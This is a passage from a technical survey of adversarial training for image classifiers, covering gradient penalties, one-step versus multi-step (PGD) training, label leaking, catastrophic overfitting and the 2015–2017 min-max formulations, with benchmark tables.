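Ororbia and colleagues also criticize Huang and colleagues for leaving out the gradient term for how the worst perturbation shifts when the parameters change. But Huang and colleagues' proposition already shows that this term is zero if the perturbation is the true maximizer and shifts smoothly.

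### Penalties against multi-step attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested double backpropagation as a defense on MNIST and two other image collections. Networks trained this way did well on FGSM images made for other networks, but Ross and Doshi-Velez write that they "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", meaning attacks that use the network's own gradients. They gave no accuracy for multi-step attacks, because these often changed an image so much that it really looked like another class. In a study with 11 people, participants read 16.4% of the altered MNIST digits as the attacker's target when the attack was on a regularized network, compared with 2.0% when it was on an ordinary network.

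Finlay and Oberman tested the squared penalty on CIFAR-10 with four strong attacks, including PGD. At a max-norm budget of 8/255, their best network reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for seven-step adversarial training. Their network trained in less than half the time and made fewer errors on clean images (9.0% against 16.3%). They call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, which is fair at a budget of 2/255, where the gap was under two points, but not at 8/255.

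It makes sense that the penalty does worse at larger budgets, because a small gradient at x does not keep the loss low further away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how curvature affects the distance an adversary has to move x when the loss is quadratic. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the label changes, and its slope at x is 1. If the loss is linear, the adversary has to move x by 1. If the slope increases by 4 per unit of distance, moving x by 0.5 is enough.

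Their method, CURE, therefore penalizes curvature directly. It computes the gradient at x and at a second point a short step away in the FGSM direction, and penalizes the squared length of the difference between the two gradients. Against 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, CURE's accuracy came within 4 to 8 points of adversarial training's. When Qin and colleagues attacked the published CURE network more strongly, its accuracy fell to 37.6%, while an adversarially trained network kept 44.5%.

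Qin and colleagues also gave a bound that shows exactly what a gradient penalty leaves out:

rise in loss ≤ |g·δ| + γ

Here γ is the linear approximation's largest error anywhere in the uncertainty set. In the logistic example, the worst perturbation gives 0.137 + 0.049 = 0.186, which is the actual rise. In the earlier model whose hidden unit switches on above x₁ = 1.1, the gradient at x is the same, but γ is 0.42.

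Their training method penalizes both terms. It again needs an inner maximization, to find the point where the linear approximation is worst, but a few steps suffice. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it used two steps where adversarial training used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, and the network was more robust at a budget of 4/255. At 16/255, both methods reached only about 6% accuracy.

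*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) returned to the plain penalty on the sum of absolute slopes, computed only on clean images. This is the p = infinity formula of Lyu and colleagues, finally trained as a penalty, with a coefficient 1.5 times the value derived from the linearization. On ImageNet it reached 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while three-step adversarial training reached 56.1% but took about 1.6 times as long per batch.

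The table compares each penalty with adversarial training on the same dataset and budget:

| Penalty | Dataset and max-norm budget | Accuracy with penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Curvature, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Curvature, WideResNet | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Gradient and linearization error | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.8% | 49.8% |
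| Gradient and linearization error | ImageNet, 4/255 | 47.0% | 39.7% |
| Gradient only | ImageNet, 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, since the networks and attacks differ between rows.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute their success mainly to smooth activation functions. With rectified linear units, as in the examples with a hidden unit, the gradient at x gives no information about nearby kinks. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with the same penalty and two kinds of hidden unit. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.8% with rectified linear units and 30.0% with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave 31.6% and 32.6%, so the choice of unit made little difference there. This may partly explain why gradient penalties had done poorly in earlier work. Finlay and Oberman, for example, used rectified linear units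 in the CIFAR-10 test above.

A recent paper, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, penalizes the network's sensitivity along a few directions without using the input gradient. The method recomputes these directions at each training step. On inputs with 784 dimensions, seven directions account for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. Training takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training is still substantially more robust at large budgets.

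## How much of the worst case does a single gradient step find?

All three papers from November 2015 trained their networks on the result of one linearized step. Such a step can find the whole worst case or none of it, depending on how much the slope of the loss changes between the original input and the edge of the uncertainty set.

Suppose an adversary can move an input by a distance d between −1 and 1, and the loss increases by 4d − 4d². The slope at d = 0 is 4, so the linearized loss is highest at d = 1, where the predicted increase is 4 but the actual increase is zero. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches d = 0.5 after five steps, where the slope is zero and the increase is 1, the maximum.

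The full step works on the same loss when the budget is smaller. At a budget of 0.1, the predicted increase is 0.4 and the actual increase is 0.36, which is the most the adversary can achieve. The full step remains the best choice up to a budget of 0.5, where the prediction is twice the actual increase. Beyond that, the step overshoots the peak. For an increase of s·d − k·d², with s and k positive, the full step is optimal up to a budget of s/(2k) and yields no increase at s/k. One step therefore works well if the budget is small or if the curvature is low compared with the slope.

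A single step has to move each of an image's many coordinates in the right direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a random point in the max-norm ball. An alignment of 1 means the gradient points the same way throughout the ball, so FGSM finds the worst input. If the alignment is near 0, the gradient at the input is almost no guide to the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

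### How training can bend the loss

Training changes the curvature of a network's loss. The outer minimization lowers the loss at the point the single step reaches. It can do this by lowering the loss throughout the uncertainty set, or by curving the loss so that the step reaches a point where the loss is low, even if it is higher elsewhere in the set.

Suppose a perturbation of size d increases the loss by a·d − b·d², where the parameters a and b start at 4 and 0, and training uses only the full step, d = 1. The increase at that step is a − b, so gradient descent lowers a and raises b at the same rate. When both reach 2, the increase at d = 1 is zero and the training loss shows no remaining vulnerability, but a perturbation of d = 0.5 still raises the loss by 0.5.

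This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient at the input no longer leads to them. Testing with the same one-step attack cannot reveal the problem, because that attack follows the same gradient.

### One-step training on ImageNet

The first large-scale evidence came a year after the 2015 papers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. The attack took one step towards the class that the network considered least likely, with a random budget of up to 16 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. (Huang and colleagues had replaced the whole batch, which worked less well on ImageNet.)

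They then tested the network with the same one-step attack and with an iterative version, which took up to 20 steps of size 1:

| Training and attack | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary, iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

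The adversarially trained network scored 77.6% on clean images and did almost as well under the one-step attack, but the training hardly helped under the iterative attack. Under a second iterative attack, which raises the loss for the correct label, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every budget. At a budget of 16, it scored 23.2% and the ordinary network scored 25.9%.

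Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples but gained nothing from it. They suggested that robustness to iterative attacks might require much larger models.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of 8, so the attack was making the images easier to classify.

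"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses the term "label leaking" for cases where a network trained on FGSM examples classifies them more accurately than clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that do not depend on the correct label.

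*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the correct label isn't used. It suggests another cause, which is that a step along the clean image's gradient can lower the loss. In the example with a and b, this happens if training continues until a = 1.5 and b = 2.5. The step to d = 1 then lowers the loss by 1, although a step to d = 0.3 would still raise it by 0.225.

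The 2015 algorithms also computed perturbations from the correct label, so label leaking may have inflated their results under one-step attacks. The effect was probably small on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images.

### A training problem with two kinds of solution

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training had failed on ImageNet. One-step training replaces the true maximum in the min-max objective with the loss at the point that a single gradient step reaches. A flexible enough network can minimize this new objective either by keeping the loss low throughout the uncertainty set or by making it low where the step lands and high elsewhere. They call the second kind of minimum degenerate.

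To see which kind Kurakin's network had reached, they compared the loss after one step with the loss after an iterative attack. On 1,000 test images, one step achieved on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was longer in the adversarially trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so the loss had not simply become flat around the images, but the gradient was less useful for finding adversarial examples.

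Tramèr and colleagues then built an attack that uses half its budget for a random step and half for a gradient step. With a total budget of 16/256, it raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than a gradient first step. One-step perturbations made for a different network, Inception v4, also caused more errors (36.3%) than those made with the network's own gradients.

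On MNIST, FGSM also found a smaller share of the iterative attack's loss after FGSM training with a budget of 0.3. The share fell from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network, from 25% to 0% in another, and from 49% to 16% in a fully connected network, whose loss stayed closer to linear.

One remedy was to also train on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken these examples by changing the shape of its own loss function. For Inception v3, the highest error rate under attacks transferred from other networks fell from 40.8% to 34.0%, but the network remained about as vulnerable as before to iterative attacks that used its own gradients.

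Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM training with PGD training on networks of several sizes, using perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The FGSM-trained networks were not at all robust to PGD and did poorly on clean images, while PGD-trained networks that were large enough resisted both attacks. They added that at smaller budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD.

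### One step from a random start

These results persuaded many researchers that one-step training did not work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, showed that a small change could rescue it at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They started from a random point in the max-norm ball, took one step of size α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clipped the result to the ball. They tested the networks with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts:

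| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the clean image, α = 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
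| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Early stopping here means testing the network with a short PGD attack during training and stopping when accuracy against it suddenly drops. This preserves some robustness in the runs that fail, but greatly reduces clean accuracy. The best random-start network did not need it.

Wong and colleagues call their method as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their PGD-trained network, but scored 4.6 points lower than the PGD network in the table, which Wong and colleagues trained with the same modern speed-ups.

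One-step training produces real robustness, at least on MNIST. Wong and colleagues tested small networks with an exact verification method that checks every allowed perturbation, so gradient masking cannot affect the result. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the verified accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random first step on MNIST, but their network was only 18.0% accurate under PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the starting point and step size. In the earlier version, the random step changed every pixel by exactly half the budget and the gradient step changed it by the other half, so each pixel changed by either the full budget or nothing. Over ten training runs on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, that version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Wong and colleagues'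 version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

The example 4d − 4d² shows how a random start can help. With a uniform random start and a step of 1.25, the adversary lands strictly between 0.25 and 1 three-eighths of the time. The loss has increased at all these points, so training on them can lower the hidden peak.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks that scored 0.0% in the table had been fairly robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues named the sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting.

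Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the loss found by FGSM, which takes one gradient step, with the loss found by PGD, which takes several, while training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. For about the first 22 epochs, the average loss under FGSM was at least 95% of the average loss under PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an input and at a randomly perturbed copy of it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

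Wong and colleagues thought the collapse came from a lack of variety in the perturbations, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, to a corner of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD's perturbations to the corners during training. The resulting network scored 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to be essential.

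They argue instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random start has about the same Euclidean length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% for a random start, which is good evidence that the randomness itself is not what matters.

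It also explains why the random start helps only up to a point. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, found that random-start training can collapse even when it appears to succeed. Measuring every 10 batches, they saw robustness drop suddenly and recover a few batches later. In longer training, robustness eventually failed to recover. All 25 runs, each planned for 100 epochs, collapsed before epoch 70.

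### What changes inside the network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel-level noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify specific filters that were responsible in deep networks.

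*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examined the weights of a ResNet-18. Within 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights remained robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness.

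This fits well with the two kinds of minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described. The one-step objective has almost the same value for the robust and the collapsed network, so minimizing it does little to move training back to the robust one. Pan also found that a collapsed network had 86% accuracy under a three-step attack, so even some multi-step tests can miss the problem.

Another explanation is closer to label leaking. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in the input. On this account, the one-step perturbation acts as the trigger. This describes what the network learns, so it is compatible with the earlier explanation of why the training loss does not prevent it.

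### Remedies and the state of one-step training in 2026

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a random nearby point. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255. But it requires double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

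Remedies that need less computation rely on noise. N-FGSM (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) draws the random start from a range wider than the perturbation budget. It also omits the clipping, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026). *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplifies GradAlign to just adding noise to the image. Li and colleagues switch to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness drops. Other methods adjust the step size during training, according to the survey of remedies in *SORA* (2026).

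Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 methods using the same networks and training settings. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| Random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 minutes |
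| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against 10-step PGD on held-out images. This works like early stopping and is why plain FGSM scored above zero. Pan, Yao and two colleagues proposed LIET, which removes label information during training.

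The benchmark's claim that one-step methods can surpass PGD depends on which PGD row they are compared with. The last row is the fairer comparison because the one-step methods include weight averaging. LIET comes within half a point of that row's result in well under half the time.

Pan's later method resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops. It reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10, matching PGD with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it reached 27.2% against PGD's 26.9%, in about half the time. None of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out even a high collapse rate. The reset cannot fix plain FGSM training on its own, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights, so Pan's method also needs two penalties that keep the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images close together.

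So by 2026 one-step training could match multi-step training at 8/255, but only with additions that the 2015 algorithms did not have.

### Could the 2015 algorithms have resisted multi-step attacks?

The later experiments allow a fairly direct inference about the max-norm algorithm of Shaham and colleagues, which is the same procedure as the plain FGSM training above. The later studies used newer networks and training schedules, so the limits for a 2015 network could be different. On CIFAR-10, the necessary changes would probably have been:

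- **Up to 6/255:** none. In this range, every method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared, from plain FGSM to 10-step PGD, performed about equally well.
- **From 7/255 to 9/255:** a random start or a step shorter than the budget, plus regular checks with PGD. Long training runs would make the checks more important, given how Li and colleagues' runs ended.
- **From 10/255:** stronger noise, a penalty such as GradAlign, or several gradient steps. Two steps may not be enough, since two-step PGD training also collapses at larger budgets.

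Plain FGSM training failed for both Tramèr and Mądry on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3. A random start and a suitable step size would probably have made it work, since Wong and colleagues used them to reach 88.8% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 89.9% for PGD training.

These experiments use the max norm, so the Euclidean perturbations that Huang and colleagues used are harder to judge. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 2,352 pixel values of a cropped image, changes each value by about 2.6/255. An FGSM step of 6/255 on a full-size image has a Euclidean length of 1.3. If perturbation length determines how well the linear approximation works, a budget of 0.5 was well within the range where one step is adequate. A Euclidean step concentrates its changes where the loss is steepest, and the curvature may be higher there. Still, their training may well have produced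 real robustness at that budget.

Kurakin's ImageNet network scored only 29.1% under the iterative attack at a budget of 2, which seems to contradict this. But its training included steps of up to 16, and the curvature that forms in response to large steps can also mask the gradient for small ones. The collapse did not occur when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on ImageNet with plain FGSM at fixed budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The training budget therefore matters as much as the test budget, and Shaham and colleagues did not report their training budget.

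## What did the 2017 paper do differently with the same objective?

The formula itself hardly changed. In 2015, Huang and colleagues had summed the worst-case loss over the training examples. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues averaged it over the whole distribution that the data come from:

minimize over θ: E [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E stands for that average, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. S can be any set, as in Shaham and colleagues' version, although all the training in the experiments uses max-norm balls. Nobody can compute the average over the whole distribution, so training still uses a finite sample. But the 2017 formula makes the goal explicit, which is a low worst-case loss on new images, and the results below show a large gap between the worst-case loss on new images and on the training images.

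### How the paper described its own contribution

In the first version, Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that Huang and Shaham had considered a version of the same problem, and list three differences:

- The earlier groups thought the inner maximization could be hard to solve. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD from random starting points often reaches solutions of similar quality.
- The earlier groups used one-step adversaries, while the 2017 paper used multi-step ones.
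- Shaham and colleagues had tested their networks only with FGSM, which Mądry and colleagues considered unreliable, citing the grey-image problem.

The last point is slightly inaccurate because Shaham and colleagues had also used one-step attacks in two other norms, though they had not used a multi-step attack.

The first version does not cite Lyu and colleagues. In the 2018 conference version, Mądry and colleagues dropped the list and credited all three 2015 papers with the first explicit min-max formulation for adversarial examples. They added that all three had used "very weak adversaries", which left the trained networks vulnerable to iterative attacks. They do not present the objective as their own invention in either version.

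Using more steps and stronger tests was a choice anyone could have made in 2015, but the claim that the inner maximization is tractable is an empirical one about neural networks.

### Restarting the search 100,000 times

If a network's loss had peaks of very different heights, the strength of an attack would depend on where it happened to start. For instance, in the earlier model whose hidden unit switches on above x₁ = 1.1, PGD finds the worst input from only about 30% of random starts.

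To test whether real networks behave like this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, starting from about 100,000 random points in the max-norm ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. The histograms in the paper's first version show only 200 restarts per image.

The runs ended at many different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. Yet the losses at the peaks were similar, with no extreme outliers. The loss dipped along the line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

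Some of the perturbations found in the 2017 paper had a negative inner product with the loss gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation, such perturbations would lower the loss, so the 2015 algorithms could not have found them.

This is good evidence that one run of PGD does about as well as many, so one run should be enough for training. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss. They therefore called PGD a universal "first-order adversary" and compared this to cryptography, where security is defined against attackers with limited computing time.

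Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out rare peaks that are much higher. If PGD reaches such a peak from one starting point in a million, 100,000 restarts have about a 90% chance of missing it. On MNIST, even a region that spans half the allowed range of every pixel fills only about 1 part in 10²³⁶ of the ball. The region's small size gives no protection against an attacker who finds it by some other method.

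Similar losses also don't show that the runs found the highest peaks, because they all used the same method and could have fallen short in the same way. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found signs of this on the networks that Mądry's group released. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off too low at all of them. Their variant, APGD, starts with a step of twice the budget, then halves the step and resumes from the best point so far when progress stalls. It reached a higher loss on every network in this comparison.

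### The recipe and its results

Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone, starting each search from a random point in the ball. They used 40 steps of size 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new starting point each time it comes up. As in 2015, the parameter update treats the perturbation as fixed, which they justified with Danskin's theorem.

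Training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. That is a factor of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, compared with 2 for the one-step methods of 2015.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest attack listed | 89.3% | 45.8% |
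| PGD on an independently trained copy | 96.0% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack was 100-step PGD with 20 restarts on MNIST and 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the attacker computes the perturbations on a second network with the same design and training, then applies them to the first.

The extra steps and restarts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by almost four points. This may be partly because forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the ball is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end cannot reach the other.

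Mądry and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. Small networks that could learn from clean images learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, and the loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks got larger.

Both networks reached 100% accuracy under PGD attack on their training images. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that the optimization problem is tractable. It also means that the CIFAR-10 network's errors under attack came mostly from poor generalization, since it classified every training image correctly but only about half of the test images. Training had almost solved the problem in the 2015 formula, at least as measured by PGD, but was still far from solving the one in the 2017 formula.

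### A target that anyone could attack

The 2015 papers used the min-max objective mainly to derive a training algorithm. Mądry and colleagues also used it to specify what a robust network has to withstand. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, the slides for a talk on the work, Mądry recommends deciding precisely what a model should be secure against, then designing the defense around that guarantee.

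Once a specification sets the allowed perturbations, any set of test images perturbed within those bounds gives an upper limit on the network's robust accuracy, regardless of who built the attack or how it works. Researchers can therefore pool their attacks and keep the lowest accuracy.

In *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited people to attack a robust network. They released its architecture and training code but kept its weights secret. They also published a digital fingerprint of the weights so that people could detect whether the network had been swapped later. Entrants submitted altered versions of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organizers ran a public script to check this limit and measure the network's accuracy.

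The best attack without access to the weights lowered accuracy to 92.76%. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a second contest, *CIFAR10 Challenge*, in the same format. No entry beat the organizers' opening attack, which lowered accuracy to 63.39%.

The slides end with the invitation "Break our model, because we couldn't". In late 2017 the group released the secret weights, so that attackers could use the networks' own gradients. Croce and Hein later tested released networks from the same group with AutoAttack:

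| Attack on the released network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers' strongest opening attack, 2017 | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| AutoAttack, 2020 | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Best leaderboard entry | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

Several years of attacks lowered the MNIST result by 1.6 points and the CIFAR-10 result by 3 points. Many other defenses did far worse. Of the 49 non-randomized networks that Croce and Hein tested, 13 fell more than 10 points from their published figures, and 8 fell more than 30. One MNIST network went from 64.25% to zero.

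The small losses support the conjecture about PGD reasonably well, but the strongest single component of AutoAttack on the MNIST network was Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. It lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Mądry and colleagues had instead expected a network robust to PGD to be even more robust to attacks that don't use gradients.

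On RobustBench, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network ranked 79th of 99 entries in April 2026. The top-ranked network has 73.71% robust accuracy at the same budget and 93.68% clean accuracy. It is also adversarially trained, but it is much larger and its training used 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first.

The best network for which the leaderboard lists no extra or synthetic data scores 58.09%. So about half of the 30-point gain since 2017 is associated with more data, as one would expect if generalization were the main problem.

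AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The second-ranked network scored higher against it than the first-ranked one, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the second-ranked network lowered its score to 73.10%.

### Is the solution really a saddle point?

A saddle point is a model θ* and a choice of perturbations δ* such that the adversary cannot raise the loss by changing δ* alone, and the learner cannot lower it by changing θ* alone. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

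Because the adversary moves second in the min-max objective, a solution only has to be a Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as the correct notion for games where the players move in turn. Every saddle point is a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the reverse holds only under extra conditions.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, the adversary picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is (w − δ)². The learner does best with w = 0, where the worst-case loss is 1, at δ = 1 or δ = −1. This solves the min-max problem but is not a saddle point, because if δ stayed at 1, the learner would move to w = 1 and have zero loss. The adversary would then switch to δ = −1.

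Randomizing fixes this. If the adversary chooses between 1 and −1 by tossing a coin, the expected loss is w² + 1. The learner's best choice is still w = 0, and now neither side gains by changing.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist if both the classifier and the adversary can randomize. An exact equilibrium also exists if some randomized classifier attains the lowest possible risk. An adversary that doesn't know which classifier it faces can then do as much damage as one that does.

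Without randomization, the answer depends on the details of the game:

- Pinot and colleagues showed in 2020 that no equilibrium exists for one type of adversary. As Balcan and colleagues explain, that adversary does not bother to attack when the attack would leave the prediction unchanged.
- *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) shows that approximate equilibria do exist under the standard budget, if the classifier can divide the input space in any way at all. A network with a fixed architecture has less freedom.
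- *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies a related game in which the adversary shifts the data distribution. Its proof that a Nash equilibrium exists requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which rules out most neural networks. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under weaker conditions.

For a linear classifier, alternating between adversary and learner can fail to converge, but Balcan and colleagues found an exact equilibrium of the same game. In the earlier example of a feature that averages +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, the adversary at equilibrium shifts the feature by only 0.1, which makes both averages zero and the feature useless. The learner gives it no weight, so no other shift would help the adversary more. Alternating best responses miss this solution because the adversary always shifts the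 feature by its full budget of 0.25.

The 2017 results suggest that PGD training does not reach a saddle point on real networks. At a saddle point, no other network could do better on the perturbed images than the network they were made for. But the CIFAR-10 network scored 64.2% on images made for an independently trained copy of it. The copy presumably scored about 50% on those images, as the first network did on images made for it. This evidence is indirect because it compares accuracy on test images, while a saddle point is defined in terms of the loss.

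For neural networks, "saddle point problem" is mostly another name for the min-max form. The security guarantee requires only that the trained network have a low loss at its own worst-case inputs, so it does not depend on a saddle point.

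## Why did the 2015 papers not change how networks were trained?

The min-max objective was public for 19 months before PGD training made it popular. In that time, most researchers who trained on adversarial examples kept using FGSM, and many others worked on defenses unrelated to worst-case optimization. Several of the people best placed to build on the 2015 papers had read at least one of them, so unfamiliarity with the papers does not fully explain why training methods stayed the same.

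### Where the papers appeared

Huang and colleagues submitted their paper to the 2016 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences on neural networks. The organizers announced the accepted papers on 8 February 2016, according to the blog Nuit Blanche (2016). The paper is missing from ICLR's *Accepted Papers (Conference Track)* and from the 80 titles in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2016*. The group may still have presented it in the smaller workshop track, to which ICLR planned to invite some rejected submissions.

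The conference did accept work on adversarial perturbations. Sabour and colleagues described an attack that makes a network's internal representation of one image resemble that of another. Miyato and colleagues presented virtual adversarial training, a worst-case method for improving accuracy on ordinary test data. Judging by the titles, no accepted paper proposed a defense.

Lyu and colleagues presented their paper at a data-mining conference, where fewer neural-network researchers would have seen it. Shaham and colleagues published theirs in the journal *Neurocomputing* in 2018, the same year that Mądry and colleagues presented PGD training as a poster at ICLR. The published title replaced the preprint's "neural nets" with "supervised models".

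| Method | Preprint | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | July 2015 | ICLR 2016, poster |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2015 | Not on the ICLR 2016 conference list |
| Shaham and colleagues | November 2015 | *Neurocomputing*, 2018 |
| Lyu and colleagues | November 2015 | IEEE data-mining conference, 2015 |
| PGD training | June 2017 | ICLR 2018, poster |

### What researchers used instead

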